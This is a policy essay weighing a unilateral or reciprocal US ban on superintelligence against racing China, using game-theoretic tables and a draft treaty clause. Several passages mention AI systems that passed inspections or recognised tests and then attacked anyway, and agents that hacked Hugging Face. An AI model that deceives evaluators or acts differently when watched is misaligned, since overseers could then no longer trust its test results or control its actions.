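Washington might well interfere with a Chinese bid for superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that major powers may soon deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. AI projects are vulnerable to cyberattacks and other sabotage, so a country could disable a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. Expecting this, the rival would not try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and say they are describing a strategic situation, not recommending attacks. Schmidt does not seem opposed to competition with China, since he led the national commission that in 2021 urged more military spending on AI.

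If they are right, the United States could still defend itself under an American ban with its intelligence agencies, military hackers and missiles. The kind of Chinese project most likely to succeed, with a large share of the country's chips in a few places, would also be the easiest to find and damage. But a threat of sabotage works only if the Americans notice the project in time and can still get into it. The Act could make both harder if its ban on systems that hack past restrictions also covered the military's models.

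*Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds this kind of deterrence promising but raises several doubts about it. Sabotage would probably slow AI development rather than stop it for good. Each attack could escalate into a wider military conflict. If projects became very resistant to hacking and physical sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and that situation would be dangerously unstable.

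Deterrence also puts the leading country at risk, and that is currently the United States. Bauschard, a critic of the race who writes about education and AI, cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American projects before their advantage became permanent. That risk counts against continued development when comparing it with a ban.

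### Whether informed governments would want a ban

MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, has a more radical reason to doubt that China would race. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of its online companion to a book on superintelligence, argues that building superintelligence with anything like present knowledge would kill everyone. On this view, a government that understood the danger would have no reason to build it and would want to stop others from doing so. Even North Korea, which defied international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them on its enemies.

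MIRI concedes that some leaders might misjudge the odds. A ruler who saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of extinction might be reckless enough to try building superintelligence. MIRI says a coalition of the major powers would monitor such a country, threaten it and, as a last resort, use force. It cites the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent.

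The reasoning holds if leaders come to share MIRI's near-certainty, but little in the 2026 evidence compels them to. Anthropic rates the risk from its own models as low, and Chinese officials mostly regard AI as governable. The comparison with North Korea also offers little support, because North Korea has refrained from using nuclear weapons but did build them, and according to MIRI, building a superintelligence is itself the fatal step. Iran is also a poor precedent for dealing with China, which has its own nuclear arsenal and would have to belong to the coalition.

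A weaker version of the argument still holds. It requires Beijing to believe that a superintelligence would be more likely to harm the Party than to serve it, not that disaster is certain. The records of the July incidents might move Chinese leaders some way toward that view. If Bessent's exchange on testing methods goes ahead, American officials could show their Chinese counterparts how Mythos 5 gave the right answers and then attacked anyway.

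That result also shows how easily a government could believe in control it didn't have. An inspector who only questioned Mythos 5 would have come away reassured. A Chinese team whose model passed every test, partly because it recognized the tests, might sincerely tell Xi that the system was safe. Such mistaken confidence makes China more likely to go ahead, but the result would be a disaster for everyone, not Chinese rule. Supporters of a ban therefore have reason to be more concerned about what happens in China than the Act reflects, and opponents have reason to stop describing a Chinese superintelligence as a prize.

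### Power from AI short of superintelligence

A better reply from opponents of a ban is that China might not need superintelligence. AI that people can mostly control could still bring a large military advantage, especially in hacking and drone warfare. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far from superintelligent. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over much of the world's internet-connected machinery. A government that could direct such a swarm would have a formidable weapon, even if the swarm sometimes attacked the wrong target.

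In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) doubts that a lead in AI models would bring this much power. To produce drones and use them in a war, a country with better benchmark scores still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the equipment to where the fighting is. He asks people who warn about a Chinese lead to name a specific ability it would give China that the United States couldn't counter.

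That is the right question, but the answer may not support his side. China already has an enormous manufacturing base, so for drones in particular, better models could be what it lacks.

How much this matters depends on the ban. A law that banned only superintelligence would give China little advantage of this kind, since American companies could still build military and defensive AI. The Sanders-Casar Act sets a much lower threshold and could deprive American forces of some of the best tools for defending networks, as could a ban on recursive self-improvement. But that would give China a familiar kind of advantage, and the United States could respond by repealing the law, catching up and buying countermeasures. This reply therefore supports the claim that a ban would leave the United States weaker for years more than the claim that it would leave the country permanently under China's control.

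### Amodei's two fears

Bauschard accuses Amodei of a "deeper contradiction." Amodei warns in his writing on safety that AI could escape human control, but Bauschard says his writing on China assumes that the same systems will obediently serve the state that built them.

The passage Bauschard quotes doesn't support this. Amodei writes that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing." He adds that "even if they avoid those risks," they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He is describing both halves of the dilemma, and he can consistently fear that these projects will lose control of their AI and that, if they keep control, they will use it against democracies. His drone example also doesn't require superintelligence.

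A narrower criticism is fair, which is that Amodei's phrase "carefully preventing" is too generous to American companies in 2026. Mythos 5 is Anthropic's own model, and he says in the same essay that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. If American companies can't yet prevent such failures, their safety advantage over Chinese ones is smaller than he implies, so he has less reason to insist on staying ahead.

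Amodei's two fears also conflict. A lead is worth having only if its owner can control what it builds, so the more he fears losing control, the less he should be willing to risk to keep the lead. He would let democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. That limit makes sense for someone who thinks loss of control is a real but moderate danger. But someone who thinks it is likely at the present pace could reasonably accept a slowdown that used up the whole lead, provided the extra time made either country's system less likely to escape control.

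## Comparing the policies with numbers

The fifth assumption is that Chinese dominance would be worse than the risks of carrying on. Judging it is partly arithmetic, because a legislator has to consider both how bad each outcome would be and how likely it is under each policy. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates, and are mainly useful for finding which disagreements would change a vote.

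Suppose the legislator scores four outcomes from 0 to 100:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| People lose control of a superintelligence | 0 |
| China builds a superintelligence and controls it | 30 |
| Nobody builds one | 80 |
| The United States builds one and controls it | 100 |

The rest of the comparison depends mostly on two probabilities. The first, c, is the chance that whoever builds a superintelligence keeps control of it. The second, q, is the chance that, if the United States stops alone, China builds one before Congress could repeal the ban and American companies could regain the lead.

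Suppose the United States has a 90% chance of winning if both countries race. Carrying on is then worth c × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 30), or 93c. If c is 0.6, that comes to 55.8.

With these scores, the fifth assumption holds whenever c is above about 0.32, because 93c is then more than 30. But a ban doesn't make Chinese dominance certain, so it can still be the better policy even if the assumption is true.

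Under a unilateral ban, China builds a superintelligence with probability q, and otherwise nobody does. If nobody builds one, the outcome scores 80. If China builds one, the outcome is worth 30c after allowing for the risk that China loses control. With c at 0.6, the ban is worth 80 − 62q, which beats carrying on only if q is below about 0.39. A legislator who thought China had an even chance of going ahead alone should therefore vote against a unilateral ban, despite believing that racing has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

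| Chance of keeping control (c) | Value of carrying on | Value of a unilateral ban | The ban wins if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.3 | 80 − 77q | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 27.9 | 80 − 71q | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 55.8 | 80 − 62q | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 74.4 | 80 − 56q | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 83.7 | 80 − 53q | Never |

The ban beats racing more easily as control gets harder, because racing then offers little benefit and a substantial chance of disaster. If c is above about 0.86, even a global ban that everyone obeyed would be worth less than carrying on without one.

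The July 2026 incidents are a reason to doubt a high c, and Beijing's present spending is some reason to doubt a high q, but neither is nearly enough to determine a value. The scores apply only to a ban on superintelligence itself, because crossing the lower threshold in the Sanders-Casar Act would bring neither the prize nor the danger that the scores represent.

### Adding an offer to China

A reciprocal ban does better than either policy over a wide range of values of q. Suppose Washington offers to stop if Beijing does, Beijing has a 40 percent chance of agreeing, and both race if it refuses. The expected value of the offer is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 55.8, or about 65.5. A unilateral ban has a higher expected value only if q is below about 0.23.

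In this simple version, making the offer can't hurt the United States as long as c is below 0.86, because a refusal leaves its position unchanged. Even a 5 percent chance of agreement would raise the value from 55.8 to 57. So a legislator who thinks Beijing would almost certainly refuse still has a reason to support making the offer.

The United States could also pause first, for a limited time, and resume if the talks fail. If the lost time cut its chance of winning from 90 to 70 percent, the race after a failed pause would be worth 0.6 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 30), or 47.4. To match the value of the reciprocal offer, the pause would have to raise the chance of agreement from 40 percent to about 55.

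That is a lot to expect from a gesture, though a shorter pause would need to achieve less. If it cut the American chance of winning only to 85 percent, the chance of agreement would have to rise to about 45 percent. How much a pause could persuade Beijing depends on the form of the commitment, which matters more here than a more precise value for c.

### Changing the scores

How bad Chinese dominance would be affects the result less than one would expect from the public debate. Lowering its score from 30 to 0, which makes it as bad as losing control, reduces the break-even q at c = 0.6 only from 0.39 to about 0.33. Under a ban, most of the damage from a Chinese superintelligence comes from losing the world in which nobody has one, and that loss is large whether China controls the system or nobody does.

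The score for a world without superintelligence matters much more. If it falls from 80 to 60, a unilateral ban wins only when q is below 0.10.

| Reader's view | China controls it | Nobody builds it | Break-even q at c = 0.6 | A perfect global ban loses if c is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scores | 30 | 80 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Chinese control is as bad as loss of control | 0 | 80 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
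| Extinction is far worse than anything else | 90 | 97 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Life without superintelligence is a great loss | 30 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

Katzke and Futerman use the second of these rankings in an example. A government sees a 10 percent chance that its own superintelligence would escape and a 20 percent chance that China would build one if the government held back. If the government cares only about its own survival and believes it would not survive a Chinese victory, it builds. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who worried that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. He thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The third row matches Compton's view, since every outcome short of extinction gets a high score there.

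The last row fits people with great hopes for the technology. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. An 80-year-old president might therefore privately score the outcomes quite differently from a 20-year-old voter.

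The starting scores already lean toward building superintelligence. They imply that an American government with no rivals should accept a 20 percent chance of catastrophe to move from 80 to 100. Anyone who finds that appalling would need to raise the 80. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable, so these scores may be close to how governments would behave.

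### What the simple sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that countries keep the agreements they sign. Suppose instead that there is a one in ten chance that China signs, secretly builds a superintelligence, and is noticed too late by the United States. With c at 0.6, an agreement is then worth 73.8 instead of 80, and the reciprocal offer falls from 65.5 to about 63. An agreement is worth less than carrying on only if the chance of successful cheating exceeds 39 percent. The break-even is the same for a unilateral ban, because in both cases the risk is that China builds while the United States has stopped.

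Third countries create a similar problem. A two-country agreement deserves a score below 80 unless it comes with a way to stop other countries from building superintelligence. How far below depends on which country would build it, since most American legislators would presumably score a British superintelligence higher than a Russian one.

The scores also leave out time. A five-year ban and a permanent one both get 80, although people would die during a long ban of diseases that a controlled superintelligence might have cured. But a ban that ends also allows a later, safer attempt. Suppose a global ban were equally likely to last for good or to give way to a new race in which the builder had a 95 percent chance of keeping control. Ignoring the delay, that ban would score about 84 and would beat carrying on unless c was above about 0.91.

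The inputs also depend on one another. If new evidence convinced everybody that superintelligence was very hard to control, c would fall, but q would probably fall too, since Chinese leaders would have less reason to build it. Both changes favor a ban, so a legislator who changes only c will often understate the effect of such evidence.

### When stopping becomes the best reply

The comparison so far assumes a fixed probability for China's behavior. In reality, Beijing would make a similar calculation about Washington, and the result depends heavily on what both governments believe about controlling superintelligence.

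Suppose Chinese leaders' scores mirror the American ones, so they give 100 to a superintelligence they control and 30 to an American one. Suppose also that both governments put c at 0.83, and that a country that races while the other has stopped always builds superintelligence first. Each cell gives the American value, then the Chinese one.

| c = 0.83 | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 80, 80 | 25, 83 |
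| **US races** | 83, 25 | 77, 31 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both governments race and each ends up with less than the 80 it could have had. Now suppose both governments put c at 0.6.

| c = 0.6 | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 80, 80 | 18, 60 |
| **US races** | 60, 18 | 56, 22 |

Racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, but no longer to one that has stopped, because it would then swap a certain 80 for 60. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Game theorists usually call it a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

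With these scores, the situation changes from one game to the other at c = 0.8. The United States faces a prisoner's dilemma only when c is between about 0.80 and 0.86. Above that range, Washington would prefer a race to a mutual halt, so it would have no reason to negotiate.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the general rule that the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). W is the gain from winning safely and D is the loss from catastrophe, both measured against a world in which nobody builds a superintelligence. Here W is 20 and D is 80, so the threshold is 20 percent. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent.

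The essay uses the rule to dispute an argument by Hunter Ash, who calls himself "about as far from an AI safetyist as it's possible to be." Ash argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%," because a country can't retaliate once its rival has a working superintelligence. Under the rule, the threshold is at least 50 percent only for someone who thinks extinction would be at most as bad as winning would be good.

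The odds of winning and how bad it would be to lose to China both affect how much trust a halt requires, although neither appears in the rule. In the second table, Washington should stop only if it is at least 65 percent confident that Beijing will stop too. Beijing needs to be only about 17 percent confident that Washington will stop, because it is behind and would gain little from a race it would probably lose.

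Opponents of an agreement have their best case on the 65 percent requirement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argued in 2024 that "breakout" from an agreement would be too easy, since each side would fear that the other was about to sprint for a decisive advantage. In a stag hunt, that fear alone is enough to restart the race, even if neither government wants one.

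The two governments may also disagree about c. If Beijing put it at 0.9, as its officials' faith in their own controls might suggest, China would face a prisoner's dilemma while the United States faced a stag hunt. Beijing would sign an agreement, because 80 is far better than the 33 it expects from a mutual race, but it would gain by breaking the agreement, because racing alone would give it 90. Inspections would therefore matter most if China were this confident, though a shared understanding of the risks could partly replace them.

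### Other models of the same choice

Researchers have reached different answers largely because they assume different aims for governments. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, with each state's security equal to its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone must then become less secure. But the formula leaves out catastrophe, so this conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. The formula may describe some officials' thinking well, but it can't show that they are right.

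Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) include a shared cost of hasty development in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. They assume that one country will certainly build AGI. Each country chooses a careful pace or a fast one, and a careful country with a fast rival still comes first with probability x. If coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x) × (A − B) is greater than the shared cost. With 100 for A, 30 for B and 0.1 for x, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the shared cost is below 28 points.

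They also model the race over many rounds, with countries earning something from AI along the way. Cooperation is easier if careful development earns more during those rounds than hasty development does. China's interest in diffusion therefore has some strategic importance, since a government that earns good returns from existing AI has more to lose by ending cooperation.

A moratorium that ends can be less attractive to the country that is behind. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) compare racing, which they give a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, with pausing to make development safe. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute. When the two countries are level, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about how to build a superintelligence, a mutual pause is stable in their model if the harm from a catastrophe is at least about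 1.6 times the benefit of winning. If it is at least about 8.9 times the benefit, pausing is the best choice even against a racing rival.

The results change when one country has a large lead. If the leader would win 88 percent of evenly matched races, it should pause, even alone, once the multiple passes about 1.4, but the follower should keep racing until the multiple reaches about 3.6. Between those figures, the leader should pause while the follower races, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion." It looks much like the outcome that opponents of a unilateral ban predict.

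In the earlier tables, the follower needed less persuading than the leader. The results differ because of what happens after both countries stop. In the earlier tables, nobody then built a superintelligence, which suits a country that expected to lose. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, somebody, probably the leader, still builds one safely. Beijing might therefore see an agreement that lapses as soon as development is safe as losing more slowly, unless the agreement also settled who would build the system and who would share the benefits.

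### Racing to the Precipice

All the calculations above keep c the same however close the race is. In the best-known model where c varies, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), competitors can give up safety to go faster.

Each team in the model has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum called µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, disaster follows 30 percent of the time. For each team, its own success is worth 1 and disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the teams' "enmity," so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as disaster.

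A small µ means that skimping on safety can easily outweigh a difference in skill. Armstrong and colleagues then work out what happens when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Case | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
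| Two teams, µ = 1, enmity 0.7 | 29% | 61% | 54% |
| Two teams, µ = 4, enmity 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every case, and extra teams usually make it more dangerous. An enmity of 0.7 corresponds to the score of 30 for a Chinese-controlled superintelligence. Believing that a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction implies higher enmity, and therefore a more dangerous race.

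Surprisingly, teams that know nothing about capabilities, including their own, are always the safest. In the third row, the danger nearly triples when teams know both their own and their rival's capability (full information) rather than only their own (private information), because two teams that find they are almost level both skimp on safety. In the second row, however, full information is a little safer than private information.

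The main weakness is that the best score always wins, whereas real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a small lead improves a country's odds without guaranteeing victory. In this model, cutting corners helps less, and public information is safer than private information unless small leads are nearly decisive. The paper illustrates the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s, when Soviet boasts convinced the United States that it was far behind. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had built 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union four.

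Abraham and colleagues criticize the original model for leaving out why countries invest in the race. The model also gives teams no option to stop and lets each team choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) remove both limits in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster appears when the most advanced AI gets ahead of that research. When the risk is low, steady restraint breaks down and the companies race. When it is moderate, either racing or restraint can be sustained, and when it is high, permanent racing can't be. Fudenberg and Koh focus on companies but think their results might apply to the United States and China.

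Secrecy makes restraint harder in their model at moderate levels of risk, because a competitor that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. This is consistent with the older result, in which competitors choose only once and so can use information only to decide how hard to race. Competitors who can respond to each other can also use it to enforce restraint. Monitoring China would therefore help most if the two countries also had an agreement. Without one, learning that they were level could make both more reckless.

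By the same reasoning, a failed pause could be worse than the earlier example assumed. In that example, the United States had a smaller lead after talks failed but the same 60 percent chance of keeping control. If the closer race cut that chance to 50 percent for whoever won, the failed pause would be worth 39.5 instead of 47.4. The pause would then have to raise the chance of Chinese agreement to about 64 percent, instead of 55, to be better than an offer to stop together.

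## Choosing between stopping first and stopping only if China does

The form of an American commitment to halt affects how far it could persuade Beijing and what the United States would lose if it didn't. Congress could stop American companies permanently, until a deadline, or only when China accepts the same limits. The table lists the main forms, starting with the one that leaves the United States most exposed if China carries on. It assumes, as in an earlier example, that Chinese developers would catch up at 0.8 of the American pace before the halt.

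| Form | How it starts | How it ends | American loss if China carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent unilateral ban | When the law takes effect | Only if Congress repeals it | Eventually the whole lead |
| Unilateral pause with a deadline | When the law takes effect | On a fixed date, unless China has matched it | About 2.4 months of lead for a three-month pause |
| Small first steps | With an announcement and an invitation to respond | Washington stops adding steps or reverses them | Days or weeks of lead |
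| Reciprocal law | When the countries it names accept the same limits | When one of them leaves or cheats | None, unless China joins and cheats |
| Treaty signed by all at once | When the parties have signed and ratified it | By its own terms, or when a party withdraws | None, unless China signs and cheats |

A permanent ban would be the strongest signal that the US is serious, because a government that was bluffing would be unlikely to give up its lead. The ban fails if Beijing believes the signal but keeps developing superintelligence anyway. Congress would then have to repeal it, probably after a long argument about whether China had caught up.

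A pause with a deadline also requires the US to give something up, and it forces Beijing to answer. But Chinese negotiators would know exactly how long they need to stall. They could keep the talks looking promising until the last week, when extending the pause by another month or two would seem reasonable to Congress. A few such extensions would come close to a permanent ban.

A reciprocal law is a weaker signal, since the US gives up nothing until China joins. It is still a stronger signal than a speech, because Congress would have written down exact terms that a president couldn't withdraw alone. China might never join, and the law's failure would be easy to overlook because legislators might feel that they had dealt with the problem while American companies kept working toward superintelligence.

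A treaty signals little until governments sign it, and it may come too late. Scher and colleagues think their draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they warn that advances in AI could weaken it. In the United States, a treaty also needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Bunn and Holloway (1998) report in *Arms Control without Treaties?* that negotiators in the talks on conventional forces in Europe spent most of their time on definitions and starting figures. Negotiators on superintelligence would have to define something that doesn't exist yet.

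### Osgood's small steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood set out the method of small first steps in a 1962 book and called it GRIT, for "graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction." He wanted a way out of what the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) calls the "two-nation waiting game," in which each government does nothing while trying to force concessions from the other.

Under Osgood's rules, one government announces each conciliatory step before taking it, explains that it is part of a policy of reducing tension, and invites a response of some kind. It keeps taking steps for a considerable time even if the rival doesn't respond at once, but it takes bigger risks only as the rival does. The steps should span different fields, such as science, trade and weapons. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions*, each should be small and reversible enough not to endanger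 the country, yet large and indisputable enough to convince the rival that something has changed.

Bunn and Holloway distinguish GRIT from two similar strategies. In tit-for-tat, a government takes one step and waits for an answer before taking another. In conditional reciprocity, it says what it will do and exactly what it wants in return. They cite statistical studies in which GRIT worked much better than tit-for-tat, apparently because a single gesture without a request could not overcome the other government's bureaucratic inertia. But most of the successes they found between Washington and Moscow used conditional reciprocity.

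A step of the right size is hard to find in AI. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed a major training run by at least six weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he thinks this is a slight underestimate, but even a week's delay would be unlikely to impress Beijing.

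A large gesture may not be reversible. Relaxing chip controls would be the obvious way to show goodwill, since Beijing complains about them more than about anything else in AI, but China would keep the chips if the talks failed. A three-month halt to the largest American training runs, verified by outsiders, is probably closer to what Osgood had in mind. Companies could restart the runs afterwards, though they couldn't recover the lost time.

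### The case for going first

The best reason to stop first is to show good faith. A halt that hurt only American companies would be evidence against Beijing's suspicion that calls to slow AI are meant to hold China back. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China," and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

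Lifland's reasoning is persuasive if making superintelligence safe will take many years, as he believes. The American lead is far too short to cover such a delay, so it is more useful for getting an agreement than as a head start. But his plan sets no deadline for the talks to succeed. Somebody would have to decide that Beijing was "determined to race," and people who had fought for the pause would be slow to reach that conclusion.

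If the United States stopped first, it would also help Chinese officials who wanted limits. They could point to the American halt, and their opponents could no longer use American racing as an excuse.

A halt would also leave Chinese developers with less to copy, but mostly after they had caught up. By then, Washington would have lost its lead and much of its bargaining power.

All of this depends on Beijing believing the halt is real. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), from the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that some online commenters asked what evidence outsiders could see. Others suspected marketing, or thought "paused for safety" might become a cover for training runs that had gone badly. Chinese intelligence analysts would presumably be at least as suspicious. A unilateral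 pause without outside inspectors could set the United States back by months without persuading anyone.

### The case for making it conditional

The United States keeps more bargaining power if it agrees to stop only if China does. If American companies had already stopped for good, China would have no reason to make concessions in exchange for a halt. The United States could offer China little except chips, and could threaten little except to start again.

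A conditional stop also limits the damage if China refuses, which makes it easier for politicians to support. Bunn and Holloway found that in arms control, leaders could deflect criticism at home by pointing to what the rival had to do in return. They add that officials who want quick results are less likely to take a first step when they are unsure how the other side will respond. Members of the House are almost always under pressure for quick results because they face voters every two years.

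A conditional offer does less to reduce suspicion than stopping first. A Chinese leader who thought the offer was a trap would find no reason in it to change his mind, and he would lose nothing by refusing. Bunn and Holloway accept that GRIT can do more than conditional reciprocity to change how a rival sees the country that starts it. Their main example is Mikhail Gorbachev's troop cuts, which produced more important results than any conditional measure they studied.

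### If everyone waits for everyone else

The obvious objection to conditions is that if everyone waits for everyone else, nobody stops. AI companies are already in this position. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement among their leaders that progress might soon have to slow, but also that no company could risk slowing down alone. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have said they would support slowing down if others did too, though Hassabis's answer at Davos in January was only "I think so," according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

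Both men may be sincere and still never have to act. Two rivals who each promise to stop after the other has stopped will never stop, but if they promise to stop on the same day, both can keep their promises once someone sets a date. The objection is therefore strong against loose pledges but weak against a law or treaty with a common starting date.

Companies probably can't set that date themselves. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

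A common date still wouldn't help if Beijing preferred to race, because it only solves the problem of who goes first.

An AI company can take some precautions without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. That is expensive, but OpenAI could adopt the system alone. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman has said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. Limits on capability are much harder to adopt alone, because a company that does so may lose customers and researchers to companies that don't.

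### Amodei's three steps

In the first step of Amodei's September plan, Anthropic alone commits to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the same access as its employees. The evaluators could then check its safety practices and report incidents. Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress." Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. Amodei says the steps needn't come strictly in that order.

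The plan starts with a small, unilateral step, as Osgood advised. But that step is aimed mainly at other AI companies, and only the last step involves China. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that countries are unlikely to cooperate with a system that advanced economies designed and then presented to them. That is a fair warning about the second step. The first step could still be useful with China, because any agreement to slow down will need people inside the companies who can tell whether they are slowing down.

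In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) is firmer about China than in the first part. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He also proposes a law requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

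Lifland estimates that such a waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If Congress imposed it only on American companies, they would lose a quarter of an eight-month lead, or two-thirds of a three-month lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes Amodei as arguing that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees. But if the lead is only three months, the waiting period would leave only about one month of it.

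Anthropic's own commitment is much smaller. It will experiment with a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. Lifland, who is less critical, calculates that waiting 14 days after every advance would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and he sees some value in the practice.

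The 14 days are a very weak signal to China. A delay at one company also tends to help its American competitors first, so it doesn't shorten the American lead over China much unless Anthropic is well ahead of them. Amodei does promise that Anthropic will stop altogether, whatever its rivals do, if it ever concludes that AI can't be built safely, but Anthropic would make that judgment itself.

### Altman and Brockman's limits

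A few hours after Amodei's sequel appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

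OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. OpenAI's own models have gone from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8. Because perplexity is a single number, a Chinese company could publish its score without revealing how it built the model, which is useful for diplomacy. However, the company could also hide how capable its best model is by publishing the score of its second-best.

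The proposal is closest to a treaty that everyone signs at once, with companies as the parties. OpenAI argues that companies need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind, and says that its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost." But in the post, OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Nobody in Washington or Beijing can accept or reject the proposal until OpenAI provides those details.

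Altman and Brockman also write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control over the future. Read literally, that is a promise to stop regardless of what China does. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that only shared limits can keep cautious companies competitive, and a legislator could reasonably ask OpenAI whether it would still stop if China refused to sign.

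### A reciprocal clause for the Sanders-Casar bill

The bill's ban and pause both apply at home whatever China does. Its sponsors could keep both measures but have a short pause start first and the ban start only when China's does. The following clause, in plain words, would do this by replacing the bill's current condition for ending the pause.

1. Within 30 days of this Act becoming law, the President shall invite China to adopt the same limits.
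2. The pause on training runs of 10^25 operations or more begins when the Senate has confirmed a Compliance Board. It ends after 90 days unless the Board finds that China has ordered its developers to stop such runs and agreed to admit inspectors within six months.
3. The ban on superintelligence begins on the same day as an equivalent Chinese ban. China may make its ban depend on this one.
4. The President nominates the Board's five members for fixed terms. Intelligence agencies shall show them what they know about Chinese computing. Every 180 days, the Board shall publish a finding on whether China is complying.
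5. If a majority can't find that China is complying, China has 30 days to correct the problem. After that, the pause and the ban lapse. A new finding of compliance restores them.
6. During a halt, companies may keep their existing models and store unfinished ones.
7. The pause and the ban expire five years after the pause begins, unless Congress renews them.

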